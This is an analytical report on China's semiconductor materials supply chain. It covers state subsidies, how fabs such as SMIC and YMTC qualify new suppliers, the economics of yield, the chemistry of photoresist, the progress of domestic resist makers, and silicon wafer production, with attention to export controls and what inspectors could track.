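Sinyang argues that state money sped up projects the company would have struggled to finance alone. Some of the subsidized work has led to sales. Sinyang started developing an etchant for 3D flash memory in 2018 with the help of a grant, and its etchant sales grew by more than 80 percent in 2025. Sales of its post-etch cleaning fluids, another subsidized line, grew by more than 50 percent.

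Photoresist received more grant money in 2025 than either, but the results were weaker. Sinyang's resist sales rose by more than 30 percent, and the company has won orders for ArF immersion resist, but that product is still in testing. Toyo Keizai considers Sinyang no threat to the Japanese makers of EUV resist for now.

A shortage of state money does not explain the gap well. Sinyang's photoresist grants in 2025 came to about 11 million yuan. Beijing could easily afford a hundred times that, which would be about 0.3 percent of the Big Fund's third phase. Pure ingredients, experience with recipes and time on a fab's production line are harder to buy. Sinyang lists customers' willingness to test new products as a business risk.

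The history of chipmaking equipment supports this view. State support began in 2014, but Chinese toolmakers still had only 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the export controls tightened. Their share then rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025. CSIS attributes the rise to the controls, which gave fabs a strong reason to try domestic tools. The controls may not be the only cause, since toolmakers were also improving and still receiving state money. Materials makers have had no comparable embargo, so subsidies alone will probably help them less, especially where the foreign product is better.

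At the March 2026 session of the legislature, Li called for stronger national support for chip materials, including more basic research and better management of pilot plants. He also asked planners to prevent "excessive duplication and low-price competition". Li has an interest in this, because a large producer like Sinophorus would gain if the state discouraged new rivals. Cheng reports his claim that the company has the largest electronic chemicals capacity in China, at 460,000 tonnes.

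Sinyang's report partly supports his view. It lists continuing policy encouragement among the reasons more domestic firms are entering the market and competition may get worse. Yet Sinyang is expanding too. It has started work on a site in Shanghai that will be able to make 50,000 tonnes of chip materials a year, compared with the 28,500 tonnes it sold in 2025. Its newer plant in Hefei is also growing, though it lost 39 million yuan on sales of 57 million.

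These figures do not prove there is too much capacity. Sinyang's sales of chip materials rose 45 percent by weight in 2025, and another year at that pace would take them past 41,000 tonnes. New plants also often lose money while they increase production. A subsidy is more likely to be wasted on chemicals that many Chinese firms can already make, because it may only help one domestic supplier undercut another.

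Additional makers of the same common acid would make its supply more secure but would bring China no closer to a complete domestic set of chipmaking materials. A single good photoresist maker could matter much more, yet its development grants might be too small to stand out in any national budget.

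## How fabs qualify a new supplier: YMTC and SMIC

A photoresist maker with money, a plant and a good product still cannot supply a fab until its resist passes the fab's tests and is approved for production, a process called qualification. This favours suppliers that have already passed, which in China have mostly been foreign. A threat to the foreign supply gives a fab more reason to qualify new suppliers. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and YMTC, its leading maker of flash memory, have faced such a threat for years.

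### From first sample to main supplier

Anji, a Shanghai company that makes polishing slurries and resist removers, lists the usual stages of qualification in its 2019 draft prospectus. The fab assesses the company, gets a price, tests samples, tries a small batch, checks that the product stays stable, and only then buys in volume.

Sample testing starts in a laboratory, where chemists measure metals, particles and other properties. Engineers then try the material on blank wafers, which have no circuits and cost little to lose. For a slurry, they measure how fast and evenly it removes the film and how many scratches it leaves. Blank wafers can't be used to test the slurry's effect on a real pattern, where closely packed copper lines may wear faster than isolated ones.

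Wafers travel through a fab in groups called lots, usually of 25. To test a new supplier's material, engineers treat about half of a lot with it and half with the current supplier's, keep every other step the same, and compare the yields. Chinese fabs test machines in much the same way. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala 2024), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that they often put a Chinese tool next to a foreign one and run the same experiments on both.

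Chips that work at first can still fail early, so the fab also stresses finished chips with heat, voltage and humidity. A common test lasts 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If the chips survive, the supplier gets small orders, and the fab checks whether later batches perform like the first. Liao treats this consistency as the real measure of a supplier in *Inside China's Semiconductor Materials Catch-Up*, since many materials that work in a laboratory or on a pilot line later fail because of small differences between batches.

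By now the supplier is usually a second source, with a minor share of the orders. It becomes the main source if the fab moves most of its volume over, which may never happen.

Some materials are harder to replace than others. A resist has to work with the scanner, mask, developer and etching step, and Liao points out that a fab that changes its resist may have to readjust the steps that follow. Slurries are hard to replace partly because a fab needs so many kinds. Anji put the number at five or six for a 90 nm logic process, more than twenty below 14 nm, and nearly thirty at 7 nm and below. Two fabs at the same node may also need different slurries. A company that wanted to supply every slurry for one 7 nm line would therefore face almost thirty qualifications and have to repeat many of them at the next customer.

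### How long it takes

Companies rarely publish when a qualification began and ended. The dates they do give usually also cover development or plant construction, so they are only a rough guide to how long qualification takes.

| Material and company | Published dates | What the period covers |
|---|---|---|
| High-purity hydrogen fluoride, Soulbrain (South Korea) | July 2019 to January 2020 | From Japan's export curbs to readiness for mass production, with a plant already under construction |
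| New photoresist, Tokyo Ohka (Japan) | Up to two years | Development |
| Slurry for 14 nm chips, Anji | In customer testing by March 2019 | Part of qualification |
| Etchant for 3D flash memory, Sinyang | 2018 to rapid sales growth in 2025 | Development, qualification and growth in orders |
| Photoresist, Sinyang | About 2016 to 2025 | Development and qualification, with some KrF sales and ArF immersion resist still in testing |

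The start date for Sinyang's resist comes from Toyo Keizai.

An advanced chip spends about three months in the fab, so a full round of trials with a six-week stress test takes roughly four and a half months. A material that fails twice at the last stage and passes on the third attempt needs more than 13 months before regular deliveries begin. Fabs can save time by running test wafers through only the few relevant steps. This works best for materials with simple effects, which may be one reason an acid can pass in months while a resist takes years.

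### A cheap slurry and a point of yield

Anji notes that a customer who wants to replace a qualified supplier has to weigh the cost, the time and the effect on production. YMTC's results are detailed enough for a rough version of this calculation.

YMTC had revenue of 47.04 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 and ran its fabs at 98 percent of capacity, according to *China's YMTC aims to become the world's largest NAND maker* (Tom's Hardware). Its two fabs produce 200,000 wafers a month, DIGITIMES reported in April 2026. That is about 78,400 yuan of revenue per wafer, which is unusually high because memory prices had soared.

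Suppose that 90 percent of the chips work, that the slurry for one polishing step costs 100 yuan per wafer, and that a Chinese supplier offers an equivalent for 20 percent less. Then:

saving per wafer = 100 × 0.20 = 20 yuan

loss per wafer from a one-point fall in yield = 78,400 ÷ 90 ≈ 870 yuan

The loss is more than 40 times the saving. The cheaper slurry saves money overall only if it lowers the yield by less than 0.023 percentage points.

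No fab could detect such a small difference in an ordinary trial. If yield varied only by chance, the smallest difference the fab could reliably notice would be about

2 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ number of chips on each side).

With 1,000 chips on a wafer, half a lot gives about 12,000 chips, and the formula gives nearly 0.8 percentage points. To detect a loss of 0.1 points, the fab would need about 720 wafers on each side, or nearly 60 split lots. Real wafers also differ for other reasons, so the true number is higher. So a purchasing manager can sensibly refuse a 20 percent discount even after engineers have found nothing wrong with the product.

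The cost of a point of yield also changes with the market. YMTC's revenue for 2023 was 18.7 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Chinese chipmaker YMTC files for $4.6 billion STAR market IPO*. At the same assumed yield, one point cost about 210 million yuan for that whole year, compared with about 520 million in a single quarter of 2026. Trials are cheapest in a slump, when a fab has idle capacity and its wafers earn little, whereas in a boom each test wafer takes the place of one the fab could have sold.

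### How a threat to supply changes the sum

With a gross margin of 76.77 percent in early 2026, YMTC earned about 12 billion yuan of gross profit a month. If losing the foreign slurry stopped production for a month, it would cost YMTC at least that much, since many of its expenses would continue.

Moving all production to a Chinese slurry that lowered the yield by one point would cost about 2.1 billion yuan a year. The switch would be worthwhile if the chance of a month-long stoppage within the year were above roughly 17 percent (2.1 ÷ 12). If YMTC instead used the Chinese slurry on a tenth of its wafers, the cost would fall to about 210 million yuan and the break-even risk to less than 2 percent, provided the supplier could increase deliveries fast enough to keep the fab running.

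A fab can therefore justify adding a second source when the threat is modest, but dropping the incumbent only when the threat is serious. This makes localization rates harder to interpret. A Chinese slurry with 10 percent of a fab's orders may have passed the same tests as a foreign slurry with 90 percent. An inspector who saw only the orders might conclude that the fab needed imports, even if the only remaining obstacle to replacing them was the Chinese supplier's capacity.

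The United States can also restrict supplies much faster than a fab can qualify a replacement. It can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement without the usual lengthy rule-writing (The Standard, *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*). In April 2026 such letters reportedly restricted tools and materials bound for two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker (TrendForce, *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry*, 2026). A Hua Hong unit had planned to make a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of the year. Any Chinese fab with similar plans now has reason to qualify replacements before its own supplies are restricted.

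### SMIC after December 2020

After the United States put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, suppliers needed a licence to send it anything under US jurisdiction, including materials. Officials would normally refuse licences for items needed only to make chips at 10 nm or below, and would judge other applications case by case. Japanese resist makers could generally keep supplying SMIC.

The clearest evidence on materials comes from a Reuters investigation (The Japan Times, 2024). In late 2023, the US Commerce Department sent dozens of letters suspending permission to sell to SMIC South, SMIC's most advanced plant. Many suppliers had already stopped, but the letters halted shipments of millions of dollars' worth of materials and parts from at least one company, Entegris, a US maker of specialty chemicals and contamination filters. Entegris said it had a valid export licence, according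 to Pakistan Today's copy of the Reuters report, and Reuters found no evidence that it had broken US law.

A US supplier was therefore still serving China's most advanced logic plant about three years after the listing. The listing made supply uncertain, but only the later letters stopped those shipments. No Chinese company seems to have said publicly that it won the orders Entegris lost.

The best-documented Chinese material at SMIC is Anji's slurry. SMIC was buying it before the listing, so export controls were not the reason SMIC first approved Anji. SMIC was Anji's largest customer from 2016 to 2018. By early 2019 Anji was selling slurries in volume for nodes from 130 to 28 nm, and a customer was testing its 14 nm product. That customer may have been SMIC, whose own customers were then validating its 14 nm process, but TSMC also bought from Anji.

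The evidence for photoresist is weaker. In the China Daily article *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency*, Ma (2026) cites sources at SMIC and Hua Hong who see "significant progress" in domestic production potential, which could mean anything from a good sample to regular orders. Ma also reports that the Chinese company Nata earned more than 10 million yuan ($1.44 million) from ArF resist in 2024 and maintained a stable supply in 2025. Those 2024 sales equal a little over 0.1 percent of China's photoresist market in 2025, which Frost & Sullivan estimates at $1.05 billion. They look more like trial or second-source quantities than the main supply of a large fab.

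The record is much fuller on tools than on materials. BIS, the US export licensing bureau, states in an enforcement order that the toolmaker Applied Materials applied for more than 100 licences for SMIC and its subsidiaries between 2020 and 2022. TrendForce cites a report that the Chinese toolmaker Naura supplies more than 60 percent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines. These figures cannot replace figures on materials, because knowing who made a furnace does not reveal who made the wafers and gases inside it.

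SMIC may also have felt less pressure to find Chinese substitutes than its place on the Entity List suggests. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs joined by an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. One fab is on the Entity List and works on advanced chips, while the other can import tools for older processes. They infer that the fabs share equipment. If so, the listed fab could also send wafers to the other for any step that uses a restricted material, so it would have less need for a Chinese substitute.

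### YMTC after December 2022

The US added YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, two months after the end-use rule had restricted supplies to China's advanced flash-memory plants, so the effects of the listing and the rule are hard to separate. The chief financial officer of Lam Research, a US toolmaker, later said its flash-memory customer in China had been "pretty strong in '22, went away in '23". He did not name the customer, but the description fits YMTC.

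There seems to be no comparable public account of YMTC's materials suppliers, so it is unclear which foreign companies stopped supplying it, kept supplying it or applied for licences.

Anji is again the best-documented Chinese supplier. YMTC became one of its major customers in 2018, four years before the listing. YMTC was then preparing its second generation of 3D flash memory for mass production in 2019. A new process gives a new supplier a good chance to qualify, because the fab has to test every material anyway and has no established yield that a new material could lower.

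YMTC is a likely buyer of Sinyang's etchant for 3D flash memory. Industry insiders cited by Global Times say YMTC is the only Chinese integrated manufacturer that mass-produces these chips. But foreign-owned flash plants in China could also be customers, so Sinyang's sales growth does not prove that YMTC replaced a foreign etchant.

YMTC may have incurred the kind of cost described above when it used Chinese tools. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, examined a YMTC memory chip and concluded that its simpler design was probably a response to low yields from immature Chinese equipment. YMTC denied this in an email quoted by Taipei Times (2024), saying that the change in the number of layers had nothing to do with the yield of any particular equipment. TechInsights could count the layers but had to infer the yield. Its explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how much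 it costs to change a slurry or a resist.

### Are any production lines fully domestic?

Reports of all-domestic production lines at YMTC refer to the equipment, not the materials. In July 2025 DIGITIMES's *YMTC to pilot fully China-made NAND line in 2025* described a first line built entirely with Chinese equipment. Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC moves to break free of U.S. sanctions* called it a trial line meant to test the equipment rather than mass-produce memory. It put the Chinese share of YMTC's equipment at 45 percent.

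In October 2025, market sources told DIGITIMES that YMTC aimed to use only Chinese equipment in its third fab, according to *China's YMTC aims for fully local chip production, but can it deliver?*, a summary reposted by NewMaxx (2025). By April 2026, with installation under way, DIGITIMES put the share of Chinese equipment at more than half. YMTC still depends on imported lithography machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50 percent domestic tooling threshold*, so the fab is unlikely to be fully domestic soon.

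Even if YMTC used only Chinese tools, its production line could still run on Japanese resist and imported wafers, and an inspector could track those shipments as well as before. But the new tools may help Chinese materials makers. When a fab installs a different etcher or polisher, it has to adjust the process and retest its materials, which reduces the incumbent supplier's advantage.

### Shorter tests or more trials?

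Pressure has probably given Chinese suppliers more chances to test their products. CSIS found that chipmakers have been designing US equipment out of their production lines since the controls began. A similar shift may be under way in photoresist. Li reported for DIGITIMES in March 2026 that Chinese photoresist makers were moving from pilot validation to mass supply (*China's photoresist push moves from lab wins to mass supply*).

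Individual announcements are hard to check. TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Photoresist Successfully Validated!* (2024) reports that a KrF photoresist from Wuhan Taiziwei passed validation for mass production. Validation at one fab can lead to a large contract or to orders of a few drums a month, and it does not automatically qualify the resist at SMIC or YMTC.

There is much less evidence that qualification itself has become faster. A fab under pressure can shorten the wait between tests by giving a supplier wafers, engineers and an earlier place in the queue, but a 1,000-hour stress test still takes 1,000 hours, and the fab can't judge ten batches until the supplier has made them. Sinyang's ArF immersion resist was still in testing in 2025, five years after the US put SMIC on its Entity List and three years after it added YMTC.

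A fab could also approve a material sooner by accepting a lower yield. From outside, this would look the same as faster qualification, although the product would be worse. To tell the two apart, an analyst would need the dates of the first sample and first volume order for similar materials before and after the listings, along with the yields, which fabs guard closely.

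## Photoresists

Photoresist is among the slowest chip materials to qualify. Red Avenue (彤程新材, 2026), the largest Chinese seller of chip resists, says in a draft share-listing document that customers take about two to three years to approve a new one. Much of the delay comes from the chemistry, because a resist has to change completely in one spot and hardly at all a few tens of nanometres away, whereas an acid does the same thing everywhere it touches a wafer.

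### Light, acid and heat

Resists for g-line and i-line light (436 and 365 nm) are the oldest and simplest that chip fabs still buy in quantity. They contain a phenolic resin and a compound that keeps the resin from dissolving in alkaline developer. Light alters the compound so it no longer protects the resin, and the developer washes the exposed areas away. Each photon changes one molecule at most, so these resists need a lot of light.

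KrF light sources (248 nm) were weaker, and chemists made up for this with chemical amplification, in which light starts a reaction and heat multiplies it. KrF resists were the first to work this way, according to Red Avenue's *2025年半年度报告* (2025), the company's half-year report. ArF resists and most EUV resists do the same. A chemically amplified resist has four main ingredients:

- a resin whose molecules carry "protecting groups", which stop it dissolving in the developer
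- a photoacid generator, which releases acid when light hits it
- a quencher, a weak base that neutralizes stray acid
- a solvent, which keeps the mixture liquid until it is on the wafer.

The fab drops the resist onto a wafer, spins the wafer to spread it into an even film, and bakes off most of the solvent. The scanner then projects the circuit pattern, and acid forms where the light lands. The resin barely changes until the fab bakes the wafer again, when the heat lets the acid cut protecting groups off the resin. The reaction doesn't use up the acid, so one acid molecule can move from group to group and remove hundreds. The developer then dissolves the resin that has lost its protecting groups.

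The quencher keeps the edges sharp by neutralizing acid. If the light produces 100 units of acid in the middle of an exposed line and 30 units at its blurred edge, and the resist contains 30 units of quencher throughout, 70 units of acid remain in the middle and none at the edge. However, the fab must supply extra light to make up for the acid that the quencher destroys.

Acid also spreads during the second bake. The distance it travels grows roughly with the square root of the baking time, so a bake four times as long roughly doubles that distance. A little spreading smooths out random gaps in the pattern, but too much blurs the pattern.

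*Trends in High-End Photoresists*, a Mizuho Bank study (Murashige, 2023), describes a trade-off between resolution, roughness and sensitivity. A resist that needs less light lets the scanner process more wafers an hour, but its lines tend to come out rougher. A Chinese maker that wants to replace a Japanese resist has to match its balance of all three properties almost exactly.

### Why each class is harder than the last

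Resist makers had to change their resin when moving from i-line to KrF, and again from KrF to ArF. The phenolic resins in i-line resist absorb too much of KrF's 248 nm light, which would leave the bottom of the film unexposed. KrF resists therefore use a more transparent resin called polyhydroxystyrene (PHS). The carbon rings in PHS absorb strongly at ArF's wavelength of 193 nm, so ArF resists need another family of resins, usually acrylics. Acrylic resins let the light through but wear away faster in etching gas, so chemists attach bulky cages of carbon atoms to toughen them.

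ArF resist comes in dry and immersion versions. Red Avenue's half-year report lists dry resist for 90 to 65 nm processes and immersion resist, combined with multiple exposures, for 45 to 7 nm. Immersion resist is under water during exposure and must not absorb the water or leak acid generator into it, so a resist that works well dry may still fail in an immersion scanner.

EUV also delivers about 14 times fewer photons than ArF light at the same dose, because each photon carries more energy. A photon's energy in electronvolts is about 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, which gives 6.4 for ArF and 92 for EUV. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, each square nanometre of resist receives about 290 ArF photons but only 20 EUV photons. The number that arrives varies randomly by roughly its square root, or 6 percent for ArF and 22 percent for EUV. Halving that variation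 takes four times as much light. EUV photons also free the acid indirectly. As Murashige explains, they knock electrons out of the resin, and these trigger the acid generator some distance from where the light landed, which blurs the image further.

The factory work looks easier than this chemistry, but it is hard to do identically for years with ingredients that vary. Red Avenue dissolves the solids in solvent, stirs the mixture until it is clear, lets it age, tests a sample, filters out gels, particles and metals, and bottles the rest. For one of the newest types of EUV resist, in which the acid generator is bonded to the resin, Murashige reports that suppliers need a separate synthesis vessel for every monomer and polymer to avoid contamination. A rival with the recipe would still have to learn how to make the ingredients.

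### How many layers each resist prints

A 7 nm process still needs older resists for its coarser layers. Founder Securities (2026), a Chinese brokerage, gives approximate layer counts in *光刻材料全链条国产提速 高端品进入规模化交付新阶段*, a note on China's resist industry.

| Process | Resist | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, 130 to 90 nm | i-line | About 20, more than half of all layers |
| Logic, 65 to 16 nm | KrF | 25 to 30, more than any other class |
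| Logic, 40 nm | ArF immersion | A few |
| Logic, 7 nm | ArF immersion | Can exceed 35 |
| DRAM below 18 nm | KrF | More than half of all layers |
| DRAM below 18 nm | ArF dry and ArF immersion | About a quarter of all layers each |
| 3D flash memory | KrF | The most common class, with layer counts rising |

The jump in immersion layers at 7 nm matters most for AI chips made in China. Without EUV machines, a Chinese fab has to print its finest layers by multipatterning, which splits one layer into several exposure or etch steps. Murashige judged in 2023 that multipatterning could in theory produce high-performance chips if the fab accepted low yield and slow output, and noted reports that SMIC was already shipping 7 nm chips.

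KrF is more important for memory. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor, also increases demand. Founder estimates that doubling the layers in the stack roughly doubles the lithography steps.

These layer counts allow a rough estimate of how much resist a 7 nm fab needs. Suppose it starts 10,000 wafers a month, prints 35 immersion layers on each, and uses 2 millilitres of resist per coat. Then:

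10,000 × 35 × 2 ml = 700 litres a month,

or about 8 tonnes a year. If it used 5 millilitres per coat, the total would still be only 21 tonnes. One small chemical plant could make that much. The number of different products is a bigger obstacle than the tonnage, because dense lines, isolated lines and contact holes often need different resists, and each has to pass its own tests.

Fabs also need materials that go underneath the resist. Red Avenue expects multipatterning to increase demand for spin-on carbon, which helps transfer the pattern into the wafer, and for anti-reflective coatings, which stop light from reflecting back into the resist. Hengkun, a company in Xiamen, makes both, as well as i-line and KrF resists. A fab using a domestic ArF resist would still depend on imports if the resist worked only on top of a foreign material.

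### Japan's lead

Kodak developed photoresist in the United States in the 1950s. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo began work on it in Japan in 1962, and JSR, Sumitomo Chemical, Fujifilm and Shin-Etsu Chemical followed. Four Japanese companies (JSR, Tokyo Ohka, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm) now hold more than 70 percent of the world market, and together with the American company DuPont they hold about 85 percent, according to TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026), which cites the Chinese outlet Finance WUJI.

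The market for EUV resist is even more concentrated. JSR, Tokyo Ohka and Shin-Etsu hold about 90 percent of it, according to QYResearch figures quoted by Digital Today, a South Korean technology outlet. South Korea has been trying to replace Japanese resist since Japan restricted exports in 2019, and Dongjin Semichem is still developing its EUV product. China will probably find this harder, because Korean resist makers have nearby customers who own EUV machines and Chinese makers do not.

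Japanese makers have lasted partly because they work closely with their ingredient suppliers, which Murashige considers a continuing strength. They have also bought foreign technology. In 2021 JSR acquired Inpria, an American developer of metal-oxide resists, which absorb EUV light well and may replace chemically amplified resists.

Trade statistics are a limited guide to China's dependence on Japanese photoresists. Murashige puts Japan's photoresist exports to China at 16,000 tonnes a year over the previous decade, but the customs code behind the figure covers photographic chemicals more generally. Much of the tonnage probably never went to chip fabs. An inspector tracking ArF resist would need suppliers' invoices with product names and customers, because a change of a few tonnes would be too small to notice in the customs total.

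### What Chinese makers have sold

"Photoresist" is an equally loose term in Chinese company news, where it also covers resists for circuit boards and display panels, which are much easier to make than chip resists. Red Avenue produced 5,094 tonnes of display resist at its Hubei plant in 2024, compared with 61 tonnes of chip resist at its Shanghai plant. Aisen, a smaller Chinese resist maker, acknowledges in its annual report summary, *2024年年度报告摘要* (2025), that domestic products are concentrated in circuit-board and LCD resists and that foreign companies still dominate chip resists.

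A "breakthrough" in chip resists may mean a good laboratory sample, a passed qualification, a first small order or regular deliveries in volume. Chinese makers already supply i-line resist in volume, including Ruihong of Suzhou, which supplies SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. KrF resist is now starting to reach volume supply, but most ArF products have reached only qualification or small orders.

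Red Avenue has the largest sales. It started out in tyre chemicals, which still bring in about 70 percent of its revenue, and its experience with phenolic resins carried over to i-line resist. It later bought control of Kempur, an established resist maker in Beijing. *材料让世界更美好*, a China Post Securities note (Wu and Zhai, 2026), puts Red Avenue's chip resist revenue at 290 million yuan for the first nine months of 2025. It describes the company's customers only as several leading Chinese fabs that run 8-inch and 12-inch wafers.

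Red Avenue's Shanghai plant can make 1,000 tonnes of chip resist a year. It produced 3 tonnes in 2023, when trial production began, 61 tonnes in 2024, and 141 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025. At the 2025 rate, it would use about 19 percent of its annual capacity. The company blames the low use on the long qualification period. Customers need far less than 141 tonnes for samples, so some of these resists must be in regular production. But the capacity figures do not separate i-line, KrF and ArF resists, and they exclude the Kempur plant in Beijing.

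Some of Red Avenue's dry and immersion ArF resists have passed customers' tests and gone on sale. *电子材料业务延续高增长，启动H股上市推动国际化布局* (2026), a brokerage note, reports that ArF sales grew by more than 800 percent in 2025 but gives no starting figure, so the amount sold is unclear. Another brokerage note, *电子材料高速增长，轮胎制品业务平稳* (2026), reports that a negative KrF resist, which remains where it is exposed, is in volume validation at a key customer.

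TrendForce relays a claim that Red Avenue's KrF resist has more than 40 percent of the domestic market. That figure is probably its share of sales by Chinese makers, because Founder cites an industry association's estimate that Chinese makers together supply only about 3 percent of China's KrF resist.

Nata, the best-known Chinese maker of ArF resist, publishes more about that product. Three of its ArF resists had passed customers' tests and generated sales by the end of 2024, according to the summary of its annual report, *2024年年度报告摘要* (2025). Six had passed by the end of 2025, and resist revenue had risen above 20 million yuan, according to Zhao's *前驱体与电子特气基本盘稳健，ArF光刻胶产业化进程加快* (2026). Ma reported ArF revenue of just over 10 million yuan for 2024, so sales may have roughly doubled in a year.

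These sales are still small next to Nata's ArF resist capacity, which the company puts at 50 tonnes a year. Digital Today gives an average price of about $1,800 a gallon for EUV resist. If Nata charged the same for ArF resist, 20 million yuan would buy about 6 tonnes. At half that price it would buy 12 tonnes, and three quarters of the capacity would still be idle. Fifty tonnes is six times what the hypothetical 7 nm fab above would need in a year at 2 millilitres per coat, so Nata would probably have enough capacity for a secret fab of that size. But its six approved resists may not cover all the fab's fine layers, and approval at an older node does not carry over to 7 nm.

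Dinglong, a polishing-pad maker in Hubei province, entered the business later. TrendForce's *China's Photoresist* (December 2024) reported that Dinglong's immersion ArF and KrF resists had passed validation and won orders from two Chinese wafer makers. The orders totaled just over 1 million yuan ($137,000), according to Tom's Hardware's *China developing critical chipmaking supply chains*. That buys enough resist for extended trials but not enough to keep a large fab running. Dinglong started up the second phase of its KrF and ArF plant in 2026.

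Xuzhou B&C Chemical supplied ingredients to JSR before it became known for its own resists. It makes monomers, resins and acid generators as well as finished resist. In 2021 an investment company linked to Huawei invested 300 million yuan in it. Its chairman, Fu Zhiwei, told the South China Morning Post that its KrF and ArF products had passed verification at leading foundries and were starting to scale up. He also set a five-year target for mass-producing several core resist materials for advanced nodes, which suggests that the products already verified do not cover the finest layers. TrendForce mentions a "breakthrough" in a resist for 14 nm immersion lithography in 2024, but does not identify a customer or an order.

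Shanghai Sinyang, whose immersion resist was still in testing in 2025, is further behind in ArF.

| Company | Capacity | Latest sales figure | ArF resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Avenue, including Kempur | 1,000 tonnes of chip resist in Shanghai, plus the Beijing plant | 290 million yuan, all chip resists, January to September 2025 | Approved and on sale |
| Nata | 50 tonnes of ArF resist | More than 20 million yuan, all resists, 2025 | Six products approved, small sales |
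| Dinglong | – | Just over 1 million yuan, first KrF and ArF orders, 2024 | Approved, small first orders |
| Xuzhou B&C | – | – | Passed foundry tests, according to its chairman |
| Shanghai Sinyang | – | Modest, mostly KrF | Immersion resist in testing |

These figures only partly support Li's claim of a shift to mass supply. The claim is true of i-line resists and increasingly true of KrF. It looks premature for ArF, though ArF sales are growing quickly from a low base.

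Founder reports that leading Chinese logic and memory makers are now adjusting their processes to suit domestic resists, rather than requiring a new resist to match the old one, as is normal. This could help ArF suppliers more than new plants would, because a fab that changes its bake times or exposure dose can accept a resist that would have failed as a direct replacement. The adjustments take engineering time and may lower yield.

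### EUV resist in China

No Chinese company mass-produces EUV resist, and TrendForce describes China's products as still in research and development. In 2025 a group at Tsinghua University led by Xu Huaping published a resist based on a polymer containing tellurium, which absorbs EUV light strongly. That is a laboratory result, and a production resist would also need consistent quality between batches, very low metal contamination and years of trials on real wafers.

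Those trials require an EUV scanner. Japanese resist makers have managed without one in Japan by flying samples to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Belgian research institute imec, though Murashige regards even this as a handicap. Chinese makers are much worse off, since no Chinese fab has an ASML EUV machine and foreign scanner owners have little reason to test a Chinese rival's resist. Researchers can study resolution and sensitivity by exposing small samples with other EUV sources, such as synchrotrons, but these tests don't reveal the rare defects that appear only when a scanner prints billions of features.

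The design of EUV resist may change before China catches up. JSR acquired metal oxide resists when it bought Inpria, and the American toolmaker Lam Research has developed a dry resist with ASML and imec. A machine deposits the dry resist from vapour instead of spinning it on as a liquid. Murashige thought it unclear which type would become standard.

Immersion ArF resist is the main photoresist to track for now, because a complete domestic set of materials for a 7 nm fab with DUV scanners would not have to include EUV resist.

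### Why resist has to arrive fresh

Mixed resist slowly degrades in the bottle. The acid generator can break down, some protecting groups come off without any light, and resin molecules clump into gels that later cause defects. Cold storage slows these reactions but does not stop them, so makers give their resists a shelf life of three to twelve months.

A fab has less time to use a resist than its labeled shelf life. If a resist lasts six months but spends one month in transit and customs and another in incoming tests and storage queues, the fab has four months left to use it. Even if the resist lasted twelve months, the same delays would limit the fab to ten months' supply.

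An emergency stock of domestic photoresist would expire, so a fab needs a supplier that is already making fresh batches and can quickly make more. This gives fabs a reason to keep a Chinese supplier on small, regular orders. The idle capacity at Red Avenue and Nata is valuable because they could use it to increase production quickly.

Photoresist's short shelf life makes imports of it a recurring signal for inspectors. A secret fab that depended on Japanese ArF resist would need new deliveries several times a year, and each would give the supplier another chance to notice an unfamiliar buyer. If the fab switched to Chinese resist, some of the resins, monomers and acid generators in it might still come from abroad. Dry ingredients can keep longer than the finished resist, so shipments of them could be less frequent and easier to miss.

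## Silicon wafers

Chinese companies still sell very little of the hardest photoresists to make, but the two largest Chinese wafer makers can each produce about a million 300 mm silicon wafers a month. For an AI agreement, the relevant number is how many of those wafers are good enough for advanced chips.

### Growing and cutting the crystal

A wafer maker melts very pure silicon in a quartz crucible at a little over 1,400 °C, dips a small seed crystal into the melt, and slowly pulls the seed up while rotating it. Silicon freezes onto the seed, continuing its arrangement of atoms, and forms one long crystal. A trace of boron or phosphorus in the melt determines how well the silicon conducts electricity.

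The maker grinds the crystal into an even cylinder and cuts it with a wire saw into slices less than a millimetre thick. The saw damages the surface, so the maker grinds and etches the damage away, polishes both faces, and cleans and inspects each wafer. The result is a polished wafer. To make an epitaxial wafer, the maker heats a polished wafer in a gas containing silicon. This deposits a thin layer that continues the crystal structure underneath but contains far less oxygen and fewer defects. NSIG told the Shanghai Stock Exchange in July 2026 that its polished 300 mm wafers go mainly into memory chips and its epitaxial ones into logic chips and power devices.

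An advanced fab needs extremely flat wafers because an immersion scanner keeps its image sharp only within a depth of roughly 100 nm, and the scanner's own errors use up part of that. If a wafer were scaled up to 30 kilometres across, 100 nm would become one centimetre. Wafers must also be clean, because a particle on the front can spoil the pattern and one on the back can lift the wafer out of focus.

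Oxygen gets into the crystal from the crucible, and a moderate amount is useful. It strengthens the wafer and forms tiny clusters that trap metal impurities deep inside it. With too much oxygen, clusters can also form near the surface and make the circuits leak current.

Other defects depend on how fast the maker pulls the crystal relative to how sharply the temperature falls above the melt. If the maker pulls too fast, the gaps left by missing atoms cluster into small holes, and if it pulls too slowly, surplus atoms cluster and distort the crystal. A maker of advanced wafers has to avoid both kinds of defect across the full width of the crystal and along most of its length.

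### Test wafers come first

Fabs make chips from prime wafers but not from test wafers, also called monitor wafers, which they run through their machines to measure films, count particles and adjust the process. Test wafers usually cost less than prime wafers, though the best grades can cost as much.

Chinese makers were able to start selling to fabs by supplying test wafers, because a bad one does not ruin any chips. A fab typically spends three to six months checking a new maker's test wafers before buying them in volume, and another nine to twelve months checking the maker's prime wafers. The Korea Herald's *China’s silicon wafer rise adds pressure in AI chip race* cites industry officials who think South Korean chipmakers may be using Chinese wafers for testing rather than mass production.

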